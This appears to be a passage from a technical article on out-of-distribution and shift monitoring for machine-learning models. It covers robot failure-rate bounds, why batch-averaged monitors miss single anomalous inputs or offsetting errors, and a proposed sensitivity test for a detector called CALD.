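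Robots can often check their own results, which makes their errors easier to count. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained robots with a proven limit on how badly they perform on average in familiar surroundings. They treat performance worse than that limit as evidence that the surroundings have changed. They tested this on a robot arm that grasps objects and a drone that avoids obstacles. If the limit is a 10% failure rate, four or more failures in ten independent trials would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Unfamiliar colors that do not affect the grasp would cause no extra alarms. However, the robot has to fail a few times before the method detects a change, which may be acceptable when it drops a mug but not when it flies near people.

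### What a batch says about one altered input

The 14-dataset comparison measures false alarms, meaning alarms raised when accuracy has not dropped. It does not directly measure over-sensitivity, because it never changes an input and checks whether the network's output stays the same. Instead, it compares different groups of rows, such as men and women in Adult Income or summer and autumn calls in Bank Marketing.

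Accuracy can also stay the same when a network's outputs change. If a new scanner makes a network misread 10 images in a batch of 128 that it used to get right, and get right 10 that it used to misread, accuracy is unchanged even though 20 answers are different. A monitor that looks for loss of accuracy in the batch would be correct to raise no alarm, but a doctor relying on the network for one of the 10 newly misread images would now get a wrong answer.

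A monitor that averages scores over a batch can easily miss one strange input. Almost any detector of single inputs would flag an input that scores 5 standard deviations below the mean, but in a batch of 128 that input lowers the average score by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half of the usual chance variation in that average. The lack of an alarm also doesn't show that any single answer is correct, since a network that is still 85% accurate makes about 19 errors per batch of this size.

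A simple, direct test would be to take 128 familiar rows, alter a column that the network ignores, confirm that every prediction is unchanged and see whether CALD raises an alarm. The lemma suggests that it might, because the features could move a long way while accuracy stayed the same.
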